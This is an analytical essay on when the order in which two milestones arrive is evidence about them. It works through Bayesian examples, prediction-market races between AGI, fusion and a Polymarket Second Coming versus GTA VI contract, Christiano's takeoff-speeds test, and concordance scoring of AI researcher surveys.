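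Random choice is another remedy. If a coin toss decides between two policies, the choice is not evidence about the people who made it, so the conditional and causal probabilities are the same. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, proposes randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes an organisation would otherwise adopt. One reader asked whether the market would also have to be conditional on the decision being random. That seems right, since the price would otherwise mix random rejections with deliberate ones.

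Both sides accept that the prices can mislead when a decision depends on information traders don't yet have. They disagree about how easily an organisation can prevent this, and one experiment with coins doesn't settle the question.

Dynomight's warning applies more strongly to technical milestones. A board can choose when to dismiss someone, but nobody can schedule a proof or a working reactor, and years of new information will come between the forecast and the event. Hanson's remedies can still help with decisions about funding a milestone. An agency with two equally good proposals could draw lots between them, and ask traders beforehand how likely B would be by 2040 if A won the draw.

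## When does a race between two unrelated goals tell us anything?

People also compare goals that have little to do with each other, asking, for example, whether engineers will build AGI before a working fusion plant. If the goals are unrelated, news of one gives no reason to revise the forecast for the other, so a conditional forecast adds nothing. Their order can still be evidence, but only about something that affects the two goals differently.

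Once we know the dates of two independent milestones, their order gives us no further evidence, because we can work it out from the dates. Someone who knows that astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969 and that Bernard Sadow applied for his suitcase patent in 1970 learns nothing from being told that the Moon landing came first.

The order is informative to someone who doesn't know the dates. If A and B each have a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year, the average wait for B is ten years. Someone who knows only that A came first should expect B to have taken 15 years on average, five until A arrived and another ten after that. But the order is just vague evidence that B was late. Once the person learns that A arrived in year 3, the order shows only that B took more than three years.

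Many goals that look unrelated share a cause, such as funding. If that cause multiplies both hazard rates by the same number, as in the earlier example of a boom and a slump, it doesn't change A's chance of coming first, so seeing A come first should leave a forecaster exactly as unsure about the funding as before. The dates are much better evidence. In that example, the rates for A and B are 20 and 10 percent a year in the boom and 5 and 2.5 percent in the slump, so the chance that at least one milestone arrives within two years is 45 percent in the boom and 14 percent in the slump. An arrival that early would raise the probability of a boom from 50 to 76 percent, whichever milestone it was.

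That leaves causes that affect A and B differently. Suppose both goals seem to have a rate of 10 percent a year, but somebody claims that a new method has raised A's rate to 50 percent. If the claim is true, A comes first with probability 50/60, or 5/6. If it is false, A comes first with probability 1/2. A forecaster who gave the claim even odds and then sees A come first should raise its probability to

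(5/6)/(5/6 + 1/2) = 62.5%

If B comes first, the probability falls to 25 percent.

A win for A can never be strong evidence for the claim. Even if the claim is that the new method guarantees instant success, A would have had a 50 percent chance of winning without the method, so a win could not raise the claim's probability above 67 percent. A loss could be much stronger evidence against the claim, since it would refute a claim of instant success.

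A's date is usually better evidence than its place in the race:

| What the forecaster learns | Probability that A's rate is 50% |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| A came first | 62.5% |
| B came first | 25% |
| A arrived after 1 year | 77% |
| A arrived after 10 years | 8% |

If A arrives after 10 years and B after 15, A comes first. But if A's rate were 50 percent a year, as the claim implies, A would very probably have arrived much sooner. A's date therefore nearly rules out the claim, yet someone who looked only at the order would become more confident in it. B's date is irrelevant here, because B's rate is 10 percent whether or not the claim is true.

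The order is more useful when the overall pace of progress is unknown. Suppose the claim is that A's rate is five times B's, and both rates depend on a budget that the forecaster can't see. If A arrives early, a large budget might be the reason. But the budget affects both goals equally, so it doesn't change which is likely to come first, and A's win still raises the probability of the claim from 50 to 62.5 percent. B serves as a control group, but only if it shares with A the causes that the forecaster wants to remove. Races between related goals are therefore usually more informative than races between unrelated ones.

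### The Moon and the ghetto

After the Moon landing, Americans often asked why a country that could put people on the Moon couldn't solve the problems of its poor city neighbourhoods. The economist Richard Nelson took up the question in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) and again in a 2011 article.

Apollo had a single aim, and everyone could see whether the astronauts had achieved it. Engineers could test an engine on the ground, find out why it failed and try again. The programme also required little from the public beyond taxes, and it threatened few powerful interests. People disagreed about what would count as success in the cities, and many proposals would have taken money or influence away from somebody. Nelson thought political agreement would not have been enough to solve some problems, including poor schooling, because nobody had a reliable method.

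Nelson and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz developed the point in a 2008 commentary in *Nature*, which contrasts vaccines with ways of teaching children to read. A vaccine works much the same in every clinic, but a teaching method that succeeds in one classroom may fail in the next because so much depends on the teacher, the pupils and the school. Researchers can steadily improve a vaccine, but they have trouble even agreeing on whether a teaching method is an improvement.

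The Moon landing was evidence that the American government could organise and pay for an enormous project. That makes another goal more likely to succeed only to the extent that organisation and money were holding it back. Suppose a plan to improve city schools needs both a capable government and a method that works, and an observer in 1960 gives these independent chances of 60 and 10 percent, so the plan has a 6 percent chance of success. If Apollo makes the observer certain that the government is capable, the plan's chance rises to 10 percent. Further Moon landings would not raise it more, because the remaining doubt is about the method.

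"Solving the problems of the ghetto" is also not a milestone, because nobody could agree on when it had happened. The Moon landing was bound to come first, because the other goal had no definite end point.

### Is AGI nearer than fusion?

One argument from the early 2020s puts AGI at least as far off as commercial fusion. Physicists fully understand the laws behind fusion. They have a reactor design that they expect to work, and an international consortium is spending tens of billions of dollars to build it at the ITER site in southern France. According to the argument, AGI had none of these advantages. Researchers didn't agree on how such a system would work, most doubted that enlarging existing designs would produce one, and critics called even projects costing tens of millions of dollars too expensive. If these were the only considerations, we would expect fusion to come first.

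Critics questioned several parts of the description. The physicists are confident about a reactor that releases more energy than it takes in, which is far from a profitable power plant. Government spending depends on politics as well as on how promising a technology is. The comparison also set the cost of an entire reactor built over decades against the cost of training one AI model. A fairer figure for AI would include all the computer chips researchers bought over those decades.

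Another reply is that fusion researchers have repeatedly expected success too soon, while people who forecast AI progress in recent years have often expected it too late. Suppose that in 2025 experts expected fusion in 2040 and AGI in 2045. If fusion takes 50 percent longer than they expected and AGI takes 30 percent less time, fusion arrives in about 2047 and AGI in 2039, reversing the order.

This correction is only as reliable as the record of past forecasts it is based on. Fusion forecasts have nearly all erred in the same direction, but the record for AI is mixed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The reply is persuasive if recent AI forecasts are the relevant ones, but much weaker if forecasts since the 1950s are included.

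Understanding a technology doesn't guarantee that anyone will finish it, either. In the 1940s Hitler planned a network of railways with rails three metres apart, about twice the usual width. It needed no new science, but nobody built it. A detailed theory does let people estimate how much work remains and rule out designs that cannot succeed.

Two of the argument's premises are out of date. Companies now invest far more in AI than governments and companies together spend on fusion, and ITER has postponed its main fusion experiments from 2035 to 2039. These facts help us estimate each date separately, but comparing the dates adds no further information. Even a correct ranking would not establish when AGI will arrive. If fusion is 60 years away, AGI could come first and still be 50 years away.

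The order in which fusion and AGI arrive could be evidence about the argument's assumption that goals with well-understood physics are reached sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives this assumption even odds, and thinks fusion has an 80 percent chance of coming first if it is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. If AGI came first, the assumption's probability would fall from 50 to 25 percent. But AGI coming first would not be evidence that research in general was going well, because a general speed-up would help fusion too.

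### Using one event as a clock

A race between unrelated events has a straightforward use when forecasters know the date of one of them. Halley's Comet will next pass the Sun in the summer of 2061, so the chance that AGI arrives before the comet returns is the chance that AGI arrives by then.

An event with an uncertain date can also serve as a clock if forecasters have a good probability distribution for it. They can use the usual sum over dates for independent milestones. The wider the clock's distribution, the less they can learn from the answer about when A will arrive.

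Manifold, a forecasting site where people mostly trade with play money, has a series of such races. In April 2025, *Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?* listed these prices:

| AGI arrives before | Chance |
|---|---|
| A human walks on the Moon again | 33% |
| Fusion reactors | 56% |
| A human walks on Mars | 69% |
| Room-temperature superconductors | 83% |
| The discovery of alien life | 85% |

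The fusion milestone is a reactor that runs for at least 24 hours while producing as much electricity as it uses. Manifold's traders also forecast when this will happen, giving it a 20 percent chance before 2030, 50 percent before 2035 and 71 percent before 2040. We can use these dates to turn the odds that AGI comes first into a rough estimate of when it will arrive. If AGI is independent of fusion and has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, a 56 percent chance of coming first implies a chance of roughly 9 percent a year, with a median arrival date in early 2033.

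The race between AGI and a Moon landing provides a check on the rate of 9 percent a year. At that rate, the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 33 percent in late 2029. When traders made their forecasts, NASA was aiming for a landing in 2027 and had a history of delays, so 2029 is a plausible guess at what they expected. The two races give similar forecasts for AGI, even though their percentages differ by 23 points.

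Traders gave fusion an even chance of coming before a Mars landing, yet they thought AGI was more likely to beat Mars than to beat fusion. This may be because the forecasts for fusion and Mars were spread differently over time. Traders gave fusion a 16 percent chance of arriving before 2028, when hardly anyone expected astronauts on Mars, and fusion that early would probably come before AGI. But the prices are too imprecise to confirm this explanation. The same page gave fusion a 71 percent chance before 2040 and only 70 percent before 2041, which is impossible because a later deadline can't lower the chance.

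Room-temperature superconductors, materials that would carry electricity without loss and without cooling, are a poor benchmark for timing another milestone. Nobody knows whether a practical one can exist, so traders have no good way to estimate how likely each possible date is. The 83 percent may mainly reflect doubts about superconductors. Alien life is a poor benchmark for the same reason.

The goal used as a clock must also be independent of the event it times. If AGI would help engineers build fusion reactors, fusion would often arrive soon after AGI, and AGI would come first more often than we would expect from the separate dates. The median of 2033 would then be too early.

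### The Second Coming and *Grand Theft Auto VI*

Market prices for a race are hard to interpret when the contract has unusual rules. The best-known case of 2026 was a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* was released. In February, MEXC's *Polymarket Traders Give 49 Percent Odds Jesus Returns Before GTA 6* (2026) reported the price as a 49 percent probability that he would.

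That cannot be what traders believed. The publisher had scheduled the game for 19 November, so a return before the game would probably also come before the end of 2026. In January, a separate Polymarket contract on a return by the end of the year put the chance at 2 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why are bettors wagering millions on whether Jesus will return* (2026).

The rules, which Struct's *Will Jesus Christ return before GTA VI?* gives in full, explain the difference. A Yes share would pay $1 if the Second Coming happened first, and a No share would pay $1 if the game came out first. If neither had happened by the end of 31 July 2026, every share would pay 50 cents. Let j be the chance that Jesus returned first by that deadline, and g the chance that the game came out first by then. A fair price for Yes, in dollars, is

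j × 1 + (1 − j − g) × 0.50 = 0.50 + (j − g)/2

If j is zero, the price falls below 50 cents by half of g, the chance that the game appears by the deadline. In late April, with 97 days left, Orrery's *Will Jesus Christ return before GTA VI?* showed a price of 49 cents. Polyguana's *GTA VI released before June 2026?* had priced a release before June at 3 cents in mid-March, and Orrery's market of the same name priced it at 1 cent at about the same time as the 49-cent price. Allowing another 1 percent for June and July makes g about 2 percent, and the formula then gives 49 cents. So the price was a forecast of whether the game would come out months early.

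By the same formula, the game's schedule could strongly affect the price. Rockstar Games, the developer, had earlier planned to release it on 26 May 2026. If traders had been 80 percent sure of a release by the end of July, a Yes share would have been worth 10 cents. Postponing the game to November would then have raised that price almost fivefold, even if traders' beliefs about the Second Coming had stayed the same.

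The cost of tying up money also affects prices. *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (Parry, 2026) explains how this works for the contract on a return before 2027. A No share pays out only at the end of the year, while a US Treasury bill earns about 4 percent a year with much less risk. A buyer in January who is certain that Jesus won't return but wants the same 4 percent will pay only about 96 cents for No. Since the Yes and No prices add up to about $1, Yes then costs about 4 cents even if nobody expects a return. The Los Angeles Times reported that people who bought No in April 2025 earned an annualized 5.5 percent before fees.

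This cost had a smaller effect in the contract with the 50-cent clause. Over 97 days, 4 percent a year comes to about 1 percent, or half a cent on a 50-cent share. Buyers of Yes and buyers of No would each have wanted that discount, but they couldn't both get it because the two prices had to add up to $1. The price of Yes could therefore be about half a cent too high or too low. If j is zero, a price of 49 cents is compatible with any g from roughly 1 to 3 percent.

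Some traders had other motives. Parry notes that in February the price of a contract on the Second Coming happening before 2027 rose from under 2 percent to about 4 percent. Gizmodo traced the rise to a second Polymarket contract, which paid out if the price of the first passed 5 percent. People who held the second contract had a reason to spend money pushing up the price of the first.

Polymarket offered similar races between the game and other events. Their prices in May, from PolymarketScan's *What will happen before GTA VI?*, can be converted into ordinary probabilities if the contracts had the same 50-cent clause, as prices so close to 50 cents suggest, and if the game had a 2 percent chance of coming first by the deadline:

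| Event | Price of Yes | Implied chance of happening first, by 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| New Rihanna album | 62 cents | 26% |
| Release of GPT-6 | 60 cents | 22% |
| New Playboi Carti album | 58 cents | 18% |
| Ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine | 57 cents | 16% |
| Trump no longer president | 52 cents | 6% |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 51 cents | 4% |
| Second Coming | 49 cents | 0% |
| Bitcoin at $1 million | 48.5 cents | −1% |

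The negative probability for Bitcoin shows that the method can be wrong by at least a percentage point, which is about the error that the cost of tied-up money would produce. Someone who read the prices as probabilities would have thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within months was more likely than not.

The game came out on 19 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *GTA 6 Sales Smash Records With $3.79 Billion on Day One* (2026). Neither the game nor the Second Coming had arrived by 31 July, so the rule entitled both sides to 50 cents a share. Anyone who had bought Yes at 49 cents in late April would have made about 2 percent in 97 days, or 7.7 percent a year before fees. Betting on the Second Coming in 2026 would therefore have paid better than betting against it did in 2025.

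The rule's drawback is clearer with GPT-6. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, more than two months before the game, so GPT-6 came first in the ordinary sense. But it missed the July deadline, and under the same rule, people who correctly predicted the order would have received 50 cents, the same as those who got it wrong.

### A race designed to be informative

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a race between two economic milestones. He asked whether world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. People who expect AI to transform the economy disagree about whether the change will be gradual or sudden, and Christiano wanted a test to distinguish the two views. He expected the four-year doubling to come first.

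World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Compare two paths that both end with a one-year doubling:

| Path | Growth in the four years before | Total growth over those years | Growth in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% | 157% | 100% |
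| Sudden | 4%, 5%, 6%, 10% | 27% | 100% |

On the gradual path, output has more than doubled before the fifth year begins, so the four-year doubling comes first, whereas on the sudden path the one-year doubling does. If the growth rate is multiplied by the same factor every year until it reaches 100 percent, the four-year doubling comes first when that factor is less than about 2.2. Growth then takes more than about four years to climb from 4 to 100 percent.

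Unlike AGI and fusion, these two milestones share nearly all their causes. If a chip shortage or a new law delayed the whole process by 20 years, both doublings would come 20 years later, in the same order. The order therefore depends mostly on how abruptly AI transforms the economy, and very little on when. Suppose the four-year doubling would come first 95 percent of the time if the change were gradual, but only 10 percent of the time if it were sudden. Someone who began with even odds and then saw the four-year doubling come first should raise their probability for the gradual view to 90 percent, compared with 62.5 percent in the example of the new method.

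The wording has to be precise, because a year in which output doubles usually lies within a four-year period in which it also doubles. Without the word "complete", the two milestones could occur at the same time. One online version of the question mistakenly asked when GDP *growth* would double, which would happen if growth rose from 0.5 to 1 percent.

A disaster could also produce a misleading answer. If a war halved world output and countries then rebuilt within four years, output would have doubled without any help from AI. The organisers could prevent this by counting only growth above the previous peak, as Metaculus does in its question about GDP and AGI.

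It is harder to allow for the possibility that neither milestone is reached. Output may never double in four years, let alone in one. Some people who expect a sudden change also think that AI would kill everyone before the economy had time to grow that fast. If they are right, the change would be sudden, but there would never be a one-year doubling to confirm it.

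## How well have people predicted the order?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will come before fusion power, but some older forecasts can now be checked. It helps to score the order separately from the dates. Suppose three milestones arrive in 2045, 2052 and 2070. One forecaster expected them in 2030, 2035 and 2040, which is 15 to 30 years too early, but had the order right. Another expected them in 2048, 2046 and 2071. Those dates are all within six years, but the first two milestones are in the wrong order.

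Concordance is the share of pairs that a forecaster puts in the right order. The first forecaster scores 3 out of 3, or 1, and the second scores 2 out of 3, or 0.67. If a forecaster gives two milestones the same date, the pair counts as half right, and guessing scores about 0.5. A pair can be scored as soon as one of its milestones is reached, because that one came first. Hilbert's remarks about his three problems implied an order for three pairs, all of them wrong, so his concordance is 0.

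Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation published a much broader set of forecasts in 1964. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts expected that by 1984 organ transplants would be common, satellites would carry communications worldwide and people would have a permanent base on the Moon. They expected that by 2000 there would also be fusion power, a landing on Mars and molecular engineering to correct hereditary defects.

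Matching each of those three earlier milestones with each of the three later ones gives nine pairs. Six are right, because transplants and satellites came before all three later milestones. One is wrong, because doctors can now treat a few inherited diseases by altering genes, but nobody lives on the Moon. The other two are still open because neither milestone in the pair has happened. The concordance is 6 out of 7, or 0.86, even though fusion power and the Mars landing are already a quarter of a century late. But these are only six milestones picked from a long list, and some of the pairs were easy because communications satellites were already in orbit in 1964.

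### Thirty-two milestones in AI

A better test is AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which covered 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry, winning the World Series of Poker and writing a bestselling novel. Each of the 352 machine-learning researchers who took part received questions about a few of them. Some estimated the number of years until a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, while others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

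Levermore (2023) scored the researchers' median answers in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He counted a milestone as reached if a laboratory had publicly shown an AI system that met the description. Because "feasible" allowed a laboratory a year to do the work, he compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, but thought the true number could be from 7 to 15. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9.

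He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the milestone was reached and 0 if it wasn't. The researchers scored 0.21. A perfect score is zero, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25.

Levermore compared this with what they would have scored if their forecasts had been different:

| Change to the forecasts | Brier score |
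|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.5 times further away | 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) |
| All dates 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

Scaling every date by the same factor leaves the order unchanged, so the second and third rows test the dates. Shuffling keeps the same dates but scrambles their order. The much worse score after shuffling suggests that the researchers knew something about which milestones would come first.

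That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Levermore shuffled the dates only once, and the draw was an unlucky one. From his table, the average over all possible shuffles works out at about 0.27. Somewhere between 5 and 11 percent of shuffles would have done as well as the researchers did, depending on how one rounds the smallest probabilities. (His table also seems to give 0.25 rather than 0.29 for the closer dates, which is still worse than the real forecasts.)

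A forecaster with no opinion about the order could have given every milestone the same 28 percent chance, and so expected nine successes. That forecast would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' score. So most of the researchers' good score came from expecting about the right number of milestones.

Levermore's method also discarded some of the information in the researchers' forecasts. If they gave a milestone a 10 percent chance within three years and a 50 percent chance within ten, he counted it as having a 10 percent chance within five and a half years. After this rounding, eight milestones had a chance of at least 50 percent. AI reached four of those and six of the other 24. It therefore reached the milestones rated more likely at twice the rate of the others, but eight is a very small sample.

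### Counting the pairs

Concordance avoids the rounding because it needs only the order of the forecasts. Levermore's 10 reached and 22 unreached milestones make 220 pairs in which one had arrived and the other hadn't. The pairs can be scored using either form of the survey question:

| Forecast | Right | Tied | Wrong | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 105 | 58 | 57 | 0.61 |
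| Chance within ten years | 146 | 23 | 51 | 0.72 |

Assigning the researchers' forecasts to the milestones at random would give a concordance of at least 0.61 about 15 percent of the time and at least 0.72 about 3 percent of the time. The researchers probably did better than chance, but how much better depends on which question they answered. Many of those who answered in years seem to have chosen a round number. The median was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones, six that AI reached and nine that it didn't, and pairing those six with those nine produces 54 of the 58 ties.

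The wrong pairs follow a pattern. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at generating text and writing code, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots. The researchers had given AI an even chance of beating the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* within four years, and of folding laundry as well as a shop employee within five and a half. By early 2023 it had done neither, but it could write simple Python programs and give good answers to questions with no settled answer, both of which they had expected to take ten years.

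Mathematics later departed much further from the predicted order. In 2016 the researchers gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American university mathematics contest, within 35 years. The only milestone with a later median was proving theorems fit for top journals, at 50 years. In November 2025 the AI company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human score was 90.

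If we count the Putnam milestone as reached and leave Levermore's other judgments alone, the concordance for the forecasts in years falls from 0.61 to 0.54. If the proofs of 2026 also meet the milestone for theorems, it falls to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The proofs may not meet it, because the description requires AI to come up with the theorems itself and to do so routinely. Both figures are unfair to the researchers, because AI has probably also reached some of the milestones they expected to come earlier. A proper update would judge all 32 milestones again, and now is a good time for one because the ten-year forecasts came due in 2026.

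Respondents to a later survey by AI Impacts seem to have made the same mistake about mathematics. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) asked 2,778 researchers about AI's future, including when it would be able to do 39 tasks. The researchers expected solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, to come last, in 27 years. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house ten years before that. Less than three years after the survey, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and there still seems to be no robot that can wire a house.

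### Bad dates in a similar order

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 questions in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander argues that the 2022 answers cast doubt on the first group's apparent success. By his count, nine of the 32 milestones had been reached by 2023. All nine came earlier than the 2022 group's median forecast, and the group had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of coming that early.

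Some of the forecasts were for things AI had already done. An AI called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the median researcher expected the poker milestone in 2027. Perhaps people assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do. But Alexander points out that they were just as wrong about five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey ended. The researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

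His explanation is that people habitually call a moderately hard problem five or ten years away, whatever year it is. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if they had always given the same number of years. The habit happened to produce accurate dates in 2016 but not in 2022.

This is a strong objection to the dates but a weaker one to the order, because if every milestone always seems equally far away, the dates move later but the order stays the same. Alexander also criticises the order. He calculates a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the 2022 group expected the milestones and which ones AI had reached, and calls it "truly abysmal". But the same kind of calculation gives only 0.26 for the 2016 group, whose accuracy he calls "mind-boggling".

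Scoring both groups against the same results shows how similar their orders were:

| Milestones counted as reached | Concordance, 2016 group | Concordance, 2022 group |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's nine | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Only the six reached after the 2022 survey | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Alexander's nine and the Putnam competition | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The 2022 group's score in the first row is inflated because it includes three milestones that AI had reached before they answered. Without those three, they do only slightly better than guessing. But they had moved the forecast for the Putnam milestone from 2051 to 2027, and if that milestone is counted as reached, they do better than the 2016 group.

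Concordance also penalizes the poker mistake too lightly. Anyone who knew about Pluribus would have been certain that poker came before every milestone still outstanding. The 2022 group gave poker the same date as 13 milestones that AI had not reached by 2023, and concordance gives them half a point for each of those pairs. People who don't know that a milestone has been reached can't reliably predict what will come before or after it.

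All of this evidence comes from one list of 32 milestones. The 220 pairs aren't independent, since a single surprise such as the Putnam result changes 21 or more of them at once. The results also depend on a few disputed judgments. Levermore's ten reached milestones include transcribing speech and making a video of a scene from a new angle, but not writing a good school essay. Alexander's nine include the essay and leave out the other two, although he counts both as reached when he scores the 2016 group. Using his nine instead of Levermore's ten raises the 2016 group's concordance from 0.61 to 0.69.

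There is little else to check these results against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by AI models under human direction, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The small record suggests that AI researchers can rank milestones a little better than chance over about six years, but it provides almost no evidence about rankings over several decades.

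### When the wording changes the order

The way a question is asked can change the predicted order of two milestones. In the 2016 survey, researchers who answered in years put a good history essay by AI before a convincing new Taylor Swift song by AI, giving the essay an even chance within 7 years and the song an even chance within 10. Those who answered with probabilities put the song first, giving it a 60 percent chance within 10 years and the essay 25 percent.

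Asking for probabilities often makes a milestone look further away. Levermore compared the two kinds of answer for ten of the 32 milestones. The probabilities implied a later date for five, the same date for three and an earlier date for two. Because the effect varies by milestone, a forecaster can't correct for it by adding a few years to every date.

The largest known effect of wording involves two nearly identical milestones. AI Impacts asks some researchers about HLMI, which it defines by *tasks*, and others about the full automation of labour, when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. Both questions are about what machines will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses them.

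Since an occupation consists of tasks, full automation of labour should come before HLMI or at the same time. But in every survey the researchers have put it decades later:

| Year of the answers | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Difference between the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

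Each date is the year by which the researchers' combined forecast gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about a survey that AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The survey covers 1,580 researchers but probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The gap between the dates has been shrinking since 2022, but the forecast still puts the milestones in the wrong order, 56 years apart.

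Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that no major disruption would hold up science. People may also picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks, or may answer as if automation had to be in use and not merely possible.

The questions leading up to full automation may also change how people think about it. Before giving a date, respondents consider four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking of a hard case may well make full automation seem further off. But their answers are inconsistent even within this set of questions. In 2016 the median estimate was 100 years for automating the late job and 90 years for automating all jobs, which include that one.

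Disruption to science seems the least likely explanation, since it would have to be both probable and severe to push back the date of a 50% chance by half a century or more. AI Impacts could test the other explanations by giving both groups the same instructions and preliminary questions.

Asking for years or for probabilities makes a further difference. In 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI was 17 years away among people who answered in years and 34 years away among those who answered with probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers for both milestones before any processing:

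| Question in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Both ways of asking put HLMI first, so neither explains the impossible order.

Adamczewski recommends treating the two milestones as one and combining the answers, which gives an even chance by 2073. That is reasonable for someone who wants a single date, but it hides a gap between the two forecasts that can affect whether another event is expected before or after the milestone. An event forecast for 2080, for example, falls after the forecast date for HLMI but before the one for full automation of labour. Readers usually see only one of those dates. Of seven papers Adamczewski found that quoted either forecast from the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for HLMI, and one gave both.
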